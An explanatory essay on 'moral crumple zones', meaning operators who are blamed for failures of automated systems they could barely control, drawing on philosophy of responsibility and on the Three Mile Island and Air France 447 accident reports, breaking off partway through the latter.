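# Moral crumple zones and nominal human oversight of fast automated systems

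## What a moral crumple zone is and what makes oversight nominal

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what the system did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term in the mid-2010s, after studying the history of aircraft autopilots. Researchers have since applied it to nuclear plants, self-driving cars and AI software.

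*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers have failed to learn from earlier disasters, gives the example of a nurse who checks a medical chatbot's recommendations. The chatbot recommends a medicine that is dangerous for a particular patient, the nurse misses the error, and the blame falls on her rather than the chatbot. The company that sells the chatbot can say that a human was supposed to be checking. Whether the nurse could have caught the error depends on details the example leaves out, such as how long she had for each recommendation, whether she could see the patient's record, and whether she was allowed to overrule the software.

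*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), the fullest account of the idea, uses the term for cases in which people wrongly hold an operator responsible for the behavior of an automated system over which the operator "had limited control". The name comes from the front of a car, which engineers design to fold up in a collision so that the metal absorbs the force instead of the driver. Elish reverses the roles in her analogy, so that the human operator absorbs the moral and legal impact and protects the technology's reputation.

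### Where the term comes from

The idea grew out of work that Elish did with Tim Hwang at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) traced the technical, social and legal history of autopilot and cruise control. They had expected responsibility to follow control, but in aviation, courts and the public continued to hold the pilot responsible even as automation took over more of the flying.

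The phrase "moral crumple zone" was in print by the summer of 2015, in Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes*. Elish presented a paper on it at We Robot, a conference on law and robotics, on April 1, 2016. The abstract, in University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, describes the human as a component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties when the system fails. By June, in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), Elish had dropped the word "intended" and wrote that the human "bears the brunt". This makes the claim easier to defend, because it no longer requires that anyone planned the outcome.

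This is also roughly how she separates the concept from ordinary scapegoating. People usually pick a scapegoat after something has gone wrong, whereas Elish is interested in arrangements that determine beforehand who will be blamed. Her best example is the certification of autopilots. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has still met its standard, and the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. Even an honest investigator who applied those standards would therefore blame the pilot.

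Elish thinks some automated systems have no moral crumple zone. Her example is the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine from the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made the machine release radiation while its display indicated that it had not, so technicians gave the dose again. Although the technicians were the nearest humans, the press blamed the computer and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish suggests that timing helped the technicians avoid blame, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer.

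Her two main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She chose them to illustrate the idea, so they cannot establish how common the pattern is. She also limits her argument to public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves theories of legal liability to others.

### The basic terms

An operator is the person assigned to supervise an automated system while it runs, such as a pilot, a plant controller or the safety driver in a test car. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. Quartz cites a feature Tesla announced in 2015, in which the car plans to pass another vehicle but does so only after the driver presses the turn signal. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene, as when someone sits on the porch with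 a thumb near the stop button while a robot mower cuts the grass.

Many writers also use "in the loop" for people who are, strictly speaking, on the loop. Elish, for example, applies it to airline pilots supervising an autopilot. The difference matters for control because a person in the loop can block a bad action by doing nothing, while a person on the loop has to notice the problem and intervene in time.

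In a takeover, control passes from the automation to a person, often at short notice. For example, a lane-keeping system may lose sight of the painted lines in heavy rain, sound a chime and stop steering, leaving the driver to steer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this handover and rank it as the least demanding of three things that oversight can achieve. The next is catching errors in the system's output, and the most demanding is a partnership that does better than the human or the AI alone. That ranking is in some tension with Elish's view that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute. Handover may be very difficult for the person even if it requires little of the oversight arrangement.

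Automation complacency is a decline in how closely a person monitors a system that rarely fails. One example is a writer who stops proofreading because the spelling checker is so good. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that this is often rational at first, because it makes sense to attend to other work when a system is reliable. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

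Blame is a moral judgement that someone is at fault, and liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished. In 1969 Milton Packin appealed a speeding ticket in New Jersey, arguing that his cruise control had been driving. The judge rejected the argument, so Packin was liable for the fine. A passenger who thought him reckless for speeding would have been blaming him. Blame and liability often go together, but an employer may have to pay for damage that an employee caused even if nobody thinks the employer did anything wrong. Packin's case was easy, as Quartz remarks, because he had switched on the device and set the speed himself, so his responsibility matched his control.

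### Four conditions of control

Oversight is nominal when a person is formally responsible for stopping errors but lacks the means to do so reliably. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control in which people have "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". This matters in practice because laws now require human oversight, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems. Assigning someone to oversee a system is quicker and cheaper for an employer than giving that person the means to prevent a failure.

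Those means come down to four things:

- **Time.** Is there long enough between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment at which action can prevent harm?
- **Information.** Can the operator find out what is going wrong, and what would put it right?
- **Authority.** May the operator stop or override the machine, and do the controls for doing so work?
- **Attention and skill.** Is the operator alert, and practised enough to carry out the right action?

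This list combines Elish's comparison of accidents with the definition of ability used by human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines. No single author sets it out in this form. In Elish's comparison, the Therac-25 technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The Three Mile Island operators knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. She argues that the Air France pilots had enough information but were badly placed to act on it because of how automation had shaped their work. Time comes from the human-factors researchers, who define ability as the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose an adequate action and carry it out, and who count time among the resources this takes. They also conclude from this definition that it is unfair for anyone to carry more responsibility than their ability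 and authority cover.

Sterz and colleagues draw a similar list from philosophy and psychology. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can make a relevant difference), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can choose an action and follow through), and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). The first three largely overlap with the four conditions of control. Those conditions deliberately leave out intentions, because an operator who could have prevented an accident but did not care to is not a moral crumple zone, though she is a poor overseer.

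Authority is the easiest condition to fake. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give the person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. In practice, the distinction can be unclear. For example, they suggest that overseers who are authorized to override a system but must file a report each time may let some bad outputs stand because they fear they could not justify stepping in.

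### The time budget

Of the four conditions, time is the one that lends itself to arithmetic. The time budget is the interval between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment at which action can prevent harm. An operator can prevent the failure only if

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine to respond.

Suppose a supervisor watches carts in a warehouse over a camera link. A cart moving at 2 meters per second swerves towards a ladder with a worker on it, and the swerve becomes visible when the cart is 5 meters away. The brakes slow the cart by 2 meters per second every second, so it needs 1 meter to stop. The brakes must engage within the first 4 meters, which leaves a time budget of 2 seconds. A supervisor who is looking straight at the cart might take 0.4 seconds to notice the swerve, 0.5 to understand it, 0.3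 to decide and 0.4 to press the stop button, and the signal might take another 0.2 seconds to reach the brakes. The total is 1.8 seconds, so the cart stops 40 centimeters short of the ladder.

Suppose the supervisor is checking another screen and takes a full second longer to notice. The total rises to 2.8 seconds, but the cart hits the ladder at full speed after 2.5 seconds, before the brakes engage. If the warehouse had run its carts at 1 meter per second, the time budget would have been 4.75 seconds, and even the distracted supervisor would have had time to spare. The person who set the speed therefore had more control over the outcome than the supervisor did, even though it would be natural to say that the supervisor should have been watching.

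Nuclear engineers have worked with comparisons of this kind for decades. In 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified an issue, *Item B-17*, about a time criterion for the safety actions that plants left to their operators. The issue included whether plants should have to perform such actions automatically instead. That is a sensible question whenever operators need more time than they have, since diligence won't make them fast enough.

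Operators also vary. PNNL (2024), a US national laboratory that evaluated the regulator's methods, cautions that a single figure for the time required can hide differences between crews and between plant conditions. In the warehouse, a margin of 0.2 seconds is too small for a supervisor who is a quarter of a second slower than estimated. The laboratory's work for the NRC therefore used probabilities, particularly the probability that the time required exceeds the time available.

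A person with enough time can still fail. One method the NRC uses to estimate human error treats shortage of time separately from other influences, such as unreliable information, poor training, distraction and mental fatigue. An approval step makes these other influences more important, because the machine waits for an answer and the person can in principle take as long as she likes. She is then more likely to be short of information or attention than of time.

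### Two claims in one idea

Elish's concept combines the claim that people placed in the loop of fast automation often cannot prevent its failures with the claim that others blame them anyway. Either can be true without the other. The Therac-25 technicians could not have known that they were giving overdoses, and the newspapers did not blame them. A safety driver who sleeps through thirty clear seconds in which to brake will be blamed heavily, and most people would consider the driver negligent.

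The claim about control is about what operators could have seen and done. Evidence on it comes from accident reports detailed enough to check the four conditions, from laboratory experiments that measure how well people monitor automation and how quickly they take over, and from studies of how people approve the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

Elish bases the claim about blame mainly on headlines and official statements, including those that followed a fatal crash of a self-driving Uber test car in 2018. These show what journalists and officials said in a few famous cases. Experiments in which volunteers assign blame for invented accidents can show whether the tendency is general. Court outcomes show who ends up paying or going to prison, but they are only indirect evidence about blame because they mainly reflect liability.

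The word "misattributed" in Elish's definition raises a further difficulty, because it implies that the operator did not deserve the blame, and counting headlines cannot establish that. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which would excuse an operator who lacked any one of them. But operators in real accidents have rarely been mere bystanders. Elish herself accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island helped cause the accident and made it worse. An operator can have too little control to prevent a disaster and still make a mistake that contributes to it, and how much blame that mistake deserves is a question for moral philosophy.

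## Whether a person without control can deserve blame

The argument against blaming nominal overseers is short:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had control over it.
2. A nominal overseer lacks control at the critical moment.
3. So a nominal overseer does not deserve blame for the failure, and it is unfair to blame her.

The first premise leaves open when the person must have had control. Much of the disagreement is about this timing, because someone who is helpless in the last two seconds may have made a free choice an hour earlier.

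### Does blame require control?

Everyday judgments support the first premise. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody would hold the technician responsible. In his account, a person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts, can freely form a decision, and has suitable alternatives.

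The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have a different account, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt to machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind her decision responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street needing help, but cannot make himself go outside, fails the first condition. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets both, because she chose to rely on the coin.

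On this account, a person can deserve blame for how she decides even if she could not have changed the result. Suppose a supervisor sees a warehouse cart heading for a worker and can't be bothered to press the stop button, which, unknown to her, is broken. She deserves blame for that decision, but it would be odd to blame her for the injury, since pressing the button would not have prevented it. The first premise is therefore most plausible as a claim about outcomes. If the argument succeeds, an overseer does not deserve blame for the failure itself, but she may still deserve blame for how she behaved.

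Some philosophers put less weight on control. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that disputes about responsibility for AI repeat an older dispute about "reactive attitudes", which are feelings towards other people such as resentment and gratitude. If blame is a form of resentment, a victim may feel it before anyone has investigated who had control. But people often stop resenting someone when they learn that she couldn't help what she did, which suggests that control matters to resentment too.

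### Do overseers lack control?

The second premise is a factual claim that holds for some overseers but not others. Matthias argues that supervising a machine may be impossible because it has better information than the person, or because it works too fast and with too many variables for anyone to follow, like a program that runs sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) expects the same problem of speed in air combat, where a human will often need more time to decide than is available.

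Sparrow also describes a fighter pilot who makes the final decision but depends on a computer for his information. The computer interprets the radar data and shows other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. If the computer marks a friendly aircraft as an enemy, the pilot can decide carefully and still kill the wrong people.

In other cases the person has some control and loses it. The warehouse supervisor described earlier had just enough time to stop the cart if she was watching it, but not once she had turned to another screen. Whether the second premise is true of her depends on whether the critical moment includes the time before the cart swerved.

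### Tracing fault to an earlier choice

A drunk driver who hits a cyclist may have been too drunk to brake in time, but people still blame him because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for the idea that a person who lacks control at the time of a harm can be responsible for it because of an earlier free choice. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

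The objection that an overseer can be blamed for an earlier choice is the most serious one to the argument, because it applies even if she was helpless at the critical moment. A monitor who picks up her phone chooses to stop watching. The earlier choice can also be a worker's decision to accept the job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose aircraft have automatic collision avoidance. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but didn't, and is then "locked-in" to a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible for the result. By the same reasoning, a worker who agrees to supervise carts without asking whether the stop button works would share the fault for an injury.

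However, tracing works only if the person could have foreseen where the earlier choice would lead. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many cases that look suitable for tracing fail this test. He concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, revise what they think a responsible person has to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose. *Truth About Tracing*, a reply to Vargas, points out that a case counts against tracing only if the person is responsible, lacked control at the time, and could not reasonably have foreseen the outcome at any suitable earlier time.

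The monitor with the phone could foresee that she might miss a hazard, so her case resembles the drunk driver's. The worker who accepted the job is different, because when she signed the contract she may have known that carts sometimes go wrong, but not that she would take a second longer to notice after three quiet weeks. An employer who has run the carts for years is more likely to know that. She may also have needed the job, whereas the drunk driver didn't need to drink before driving.

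Some people might still be able to accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees to answer for whatever autonomous machines do. The proposal is more plausible for a general, who can refuse to deploy the machines, than for an hourly worker who has no say in which carts the warehouse buys.

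Tiffany (2025), in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication*, rejects tracing altogether. The criminal law principle of contemporaneity requires the guilty state of mind to exist at the time of the criminal act. Tiffany thinks this principle has good philosophical reasons behind it, and that they count equally against tracing in ethics. One could accept his view and still blame the monitor for picking up the phone, but that blame would not extend to the death.

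### When inattention is predictable

Supervisors' attention also drifts without their deciding to stop watching. Suppose a hundred people take turns supervising the carts, and ninety would miss a swerve after an hour. Replacing the supervisor would hardly change the risk, but slowing the carts or shortening the shifts would reduce it. If nearly everyone would fail in a role, the fault lies in the design of the role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that designers need psychological evidence on whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part when an automated car requires it. Without that evidence, nobody knows whether the demands on the driver are reasonable.

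This is a good excuse for a supervisor whose attention drifted, unless she knew that she was exhausted and could have asked for a break. It is a weaker excuse for one who picked up her phone. If five of the hundred would do that, the employer can predict that about one shift in twenty will have a distracted supervisor, and is at fault for doing nothing about it. But the other ninety-five would leave their phones alone, which suggests that an ordinary person could do so. Road engineers can also predict that some people will speed on a wide, empty road, and those who do are still at fault.

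If eighty of the hundred would pick up the phone, the job is probably so dull that few people could do it properly, and the supervisor deserves much less blame. There is no clear cutoff between five and eighty.

In all of these cases the employer's fault adds to whatever fault the supervisor has, because one person's blame need not reduce another's. A guard who leaves a door unlocked is negligent, and the burglar who comes through it is no less guilty.

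### When nobody is responsible

In the cases so far, either the supervisor or her employer could be found at fault. Matthias argues that when a machine learns, there may be nobody at fault. He imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can answer that the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and that a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for situations where nobody has enough control over the machine to be held responsible.

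He briefly considers having human experts check a machine's work, using the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas. He objects that its developers made it for places that have no expert. A clinic could still appoint someone unqualified to approve the diagnoses, but this oversight would be nominal. Patients would have someone to blame, even though nobody would have gained any control.

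Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers who could be responsible:

- **The programmers.** If they were not negligent, they are no more responsible for the weapon's choices than parents are for the actions of children who have left home.
- **The commanding officer.** The officer sent the weapon into battle but did not choose the target.
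- **The weapon.** Responsibility makes sense only for something that others can punish, and a machine that cannot suffer is not such a thing.

Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths. He thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would only postpone the problem, since the military pressures that favor autonomous weapons also favor removing the human.

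His argument applies to machines that choose their own ends in a fairly strong sense. A warehouse cart does not do this, and somebody chose its speed. A responsibility gap also may not always be bad. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that people accept this as long as the builders took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) discuss this comparison in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They agree that some gaps are acceptable, but reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because nobody has settled what reasonable precautions for AI are.

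In a responsibility gap, nobody deserves blame, whereas in a moral crumple zone, people blame someone who does not deserve it, whether or not somebody else does. But a gap can lead to a moral crumple zone, because people who have suffered a loss want someone to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention this danger, citing the philosopher John Danaher. Sparrow sees it in his own example, where the only apparent way to close the gap is to hold the officer responsible, who may then be punished for something he could not control. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the literature on drone swarms in disaster response, warns that people tend to blame the nearest operator unless organizations assign responsibility explicitly. All three sources give reasons to expect misplaced blame, but none of them measures how often it happens.

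### Many hands and four kinds of gap

In many accidents, control is spread across several people. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands", the difficulty of attributing moral responsibility for an outcome that many people caused. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisit the problem for machine learning. In the warehouse, one manager set the speed, another gave the supervisor a second screen, a buyer chose the brakes, and a worker put the ladder where the carts run. Any of them could have prevented the injury by acting differently, though perhaps none of them expected it. The supervisor is just the last person in the series and the easiest to find.

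Nissenbaum listed three other barriers to accountability: the excuse that software always has bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' refusal to accept liability for software they own. Blaming the computer is the reverse of a moral crumple zone because it protects the people rather than the technology, but either can hide the same manager's responsibility.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "the responsibility gap" is really four problems, which can arise even with machines that do not learn:

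| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions | A doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain public decisions | A welfare agency whose contractor will not explain the software's mistakes |
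| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfill it | A manager who considers only the technical benefits of a product |

Blaming an operator does nothing about three of the four gaps, because the operator usually can't explain why the software failed and the manager still has no reason to think about harm. It seems to close only the first gap, by giving people a culprit.

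### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats concerned with autonomous weapons wanted humans to keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force but had no detailed theory of what this meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for such control.

The first condition is **tracking**. The whole system, including its people and rules, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts around it. A system can seem to do this when it doesn't. For example, a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing for tracking therefore requires asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different.

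The second condition, **tracing**, is named after the drunk-driver argument but is a requirement on design. At least one person who helps to design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and its possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible.

Suppose the warehouse carts recognize obstacles by reflective tape, which the warehouse puts on its pallets and safety vests. A cart steers around a pallet and heads for an untaped ladder with a worker on it who has forgotten his vest. The cart alone fails the tracking condition because it treats the worker as empty floor. The cart and an attentive supervisor together might just pass, but they fail if the supervisor has a second screen to watch. The warehouse could fix this by slowing the carts or by keeping ladders out of their lanes. Santoni de Sio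 and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with pedestrians.

Neither the supervisor nor the engineer satisfies the tracing condition, because each has only half of the required understanding. The supervisor knows that everyone will hold her responsible if a cart hurts someone, but nobody has told her about the tape. The engineer knows about the tape but assumes that the supervisor will handle whatever the carts miss. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and regard it as a responsibility gap.

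Telling the supervisor about the tape would satisfy this version of the condition, but she still could not stop the cart while watching two screens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's later version is better here because it also requires that the person be able to do what her role demands. An operations manager would meet it if he knew about the tape, knew that he would have to answer for injuries, and could lower the speed. He would then be a fairer target for blame than the supervisor. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reason similarly about the 2018 Uber crash, attributing some culpability to the company and the Arizona authorities while also considering the safety driver's conduct.

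The two conditions do not guarantee that a system is safe or good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it. In that case, the conditions ensure that he is clearly culpable.

### The case for naming a responsible person

Deterrence is one strong reason to want a single identifiable person to be responsible, even when that person has limited control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the more easily people can escape blame, the less reason they have to be careful. A supervisor who knows she is responsible for the shift has a reason to test the stop button, complain about the second screen and refuse to start until someone removes it. If everyone is responsible, each person can assume somebody else will do these things.

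Victims also need someone to answer to them. Sparrow holds that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who is responsible and what their reasons were. He considers this a minimum of respect, and says that without it we treat our enemies "like vermin". In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz similarly understands responsibility as a relationship in which one person answers to another. A report that attributes a death to a dozen interacting factors may be accurate and still leave the family with nobody to answer their questions. Money does not fully substitute for those answers, and a fine may have little effect on a rich company.

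These are good reasons to name somebody, but they do not show that it should be the operator. The threat of blame can keep a supervisor off her phone, but it can't make her react faster than a human can. If she expects blame for injuries she could not prevent, she may also hide near misses that her employer could learn from. She can tell an injured worker's family what she saw, but not why the cart did not respond to the ladder or why the warehouse ran its carts at 2 meters per second. The person who set the speed can explain that choice and change it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behavior.

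These philosophers do not test whether naming senior people would deter accidents better. A senior person may also lack control, as Sparrow's officer does, or may become a figurehead who takes the blame for other people's decisions. An operator's care still matters wherever she has some control. It therefore seems best to hold each person responsible for the part she controls. The supervisor should answer for picking up her phone, and the manager for running the carts so fast that even an attentive supervisor has only a fifth of a second to spare.

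## Accident reports from Three Mile Island and aviation

The warehouse injury is fictional, so we have all the facts and can easily say who could have prevented it. After a real accident, investigators have to work out what the operators saw, when they saw it, and what they could have done. Nuclear and aviation investigators can sometimes establish this to the second. Their reports on Elish's two main cases support much of her account but correct it in places.

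### Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, heated water in a closed loop under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. The water also cooled the fuel. If it leaked away, the fuel could overheat even after the nuclear reaction stopped, because the radioactive material in the core keeps producing heat. A relief valve on top of a tank called the pressurizer opened when the pressure was too high. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water was in the whole system.

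Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, often called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), gives a detailed account of the accident's first two hours.

Just after 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling water, the relief valve opened, and after eight seconds the reactor shut itself down. So far everything had worked as designed. Five seconds later the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The control panel had a light for this valve, but the light showed only whether the valve was getting the signal to open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators assumed the valve had shut.

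A second fault kept water from reaching the steam generators. The emergency pumps had started, but a valve was closed on each of their two lines. Elish writes that no indicator in the control room was linked to the closed valve. According to the Commission, however, there were two lights, one of them hidden under a yellow maintenance tag, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. An operator found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. The Commission concluded that the delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome.

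The operators made the decision that ruined the reactor in the first few minutes. As pressure fell, two large pumps automatically began to inject about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising. They had been trained never to let the system fill up, because its pressure would then be hard to control, so they shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. They then began draining water. In fact, the system was losing water through the stuck valve, and steam forming in the reactor was pushing the remaining water up into the pressurizer. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve open.

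The operators missed several other clues. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and an emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve. At 4:11 an alarm signaled water collecting at the bottom of the reactor building. Shortly after 5:00 the main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with the water, and the operators turned the pumps off to protect them. By about 6:00 the metal casing of some fuel rods had burst.

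More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms ran more than two hours behind and at one point jammed. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the Commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel: "It wasn't giving us any useful information."

The operators at Three Mile Island had time to follow the automation, since almost two hours passed before the first known fuel damage. They also had the authority to do everything that was needed, which was to close a backup valve and leave the pumps running. But they lacked usable information and did not understand what the plant was doing, and they overrode the automatic system after it had taken the right action.

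The Commission traced this partly to the kinds of accidents regulators and engineers had focused on. They had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe, which the equipment must handle by itself because people have no time to act. They paid much less attention to small leaks, which develop slowly and depend on the operators. Because a small leak gave operators plenty of time, it may have been easy to assume that they would use it well.

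An earlier incident suggests that other operators might not have done better. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, much the same thing happened at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators wrongly interfered with the injection pumps. There were no serious consequences, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memorandum that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The company still had not sent any when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later.

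Two crews at different plants made the same mistake, which suggests that the training was more at fault than the people. Two cases are a small sample, but they are better evidence than most accidents provide.

### What the Commission and the newspapers said

Elish collected headlines from the weeks after the accident. On April 11, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story about the regulator's report was headlined "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident". Its opening paragraph was less critical of the operators than the headline, and said they made things worse "because they could not tell what was happening in the reactor". The story mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often badly designed.

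Elish also thinks that the Commission emphasized human failures over the equipment. She quotes its remark that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. In context, the remark also covers executives and officials, and operators are not its main subject. The Commission had just explained that by people-related problems it meant problems with the whole system that builds, runs and regulates nuclear plants. The sentence after the one Elish quotes names the operators, the company's management and the regulator.

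The Commission wrote that "inappropriate operator action" was the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident. It agreed with other investigators that leaving the pumps on would have prevented the damage, and objected only to treating the operators' error as the fundamental cause. The operators were poorly trained and their written procedures were confusing. Warnings from earlier incidents had not reached them, and the control room was badly suited to an emergency. Given these problems, the Commission thought an accident of this kind was "eventually inevitable".

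*Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO, similarly found that most of the eight investigations it reviewed blamed a combination of equipment, training, design and procedures. The magazine Physics Today reported that the Commission considered the operators "not entirely to blame". Elish's headlines are from spring 1979, before the Commission reported in October, so they are good evidence that newspapers blamed the operators early but weaker evidence that the blame lasted. As evidence that it lasted, she relies mainly on a 1999 television documentary in which a journalist says that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. The Commission's account shows that this is roughly true, but the journalist's statement omits why they intervened.

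### Air France Flight 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers took two years to recover the flight recorders from the sea floor. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012.

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep and the wings lose lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose. On an A330, the pilot's stick sends instructions to computers, which move the control surfaces. In the usual mode, "normal law", the computers block any input that would cause a stall. They no longer do so in "alternate law", which takes over when important sensor data are missing.

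The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. The recorders show this sequence:

- **2:10:05.** Speed readings collapse and the autopilot disconnects, probably because ice crystals have blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The copilot on the right takes control and pulls the nose up. The aircraft changes to alternate law.
- **2:10:16.** The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. The aircraft is climbing, and he asks his colleague several times to descend. His colleague lowers the nose somewhat.
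- **2:10:36.** The speed on the left-hand display becomes correct again, after 29 seconds.
- **2:10:51.** A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds without a break. The pilot flying applies takeoff power and again pulls the nose up.
- **2:11:42.** The captain returns. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Within seconds the stall warning stops.
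- **About 2:12:17.** The pilot flying pushes the nose down. The angle of attack decreases and the stall warning starts again.
- **2:14:28.** The recording ends, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The warning stopped because the measurements had become so extreme that the computer rejected them as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning came back. To someone already confused, the alarm would have seemed like a signal to stop lowering the nose. This design flaw can't explain the early part of the accident, because the crew had already heard the alarm for 54 seconds and kept the nose up before the warning stopped.

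Experts cited by the Paris appeal court say the crew could still have recovered the aircraft at 35,000 feet. It passed that height, already deep in the stall, roughly 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. That is much longer than the two seconds in the warehouse, and long enough for a crew that understood the problem to push the stick forward. Elish also thinks the pilots should have had enough time and knowledge.

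She attributes their failure to use either partly to the fading of skills when pilots mostly watch a computer fly, an effect that researchers have tested in experiments. Long-haul flying provides little practice. According to the BEA, the copilot on the right had flown 368 hours in the six months before the crash but made only 18 takeoffs and 16 landings. All three pilots had, however, done a simulator exercise with unreliable speed readings during the previous training season.

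The two sidesticks on an A330 move separately, which made cooperation harder because neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. At 2:11:37 the copilot on the left took control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so.

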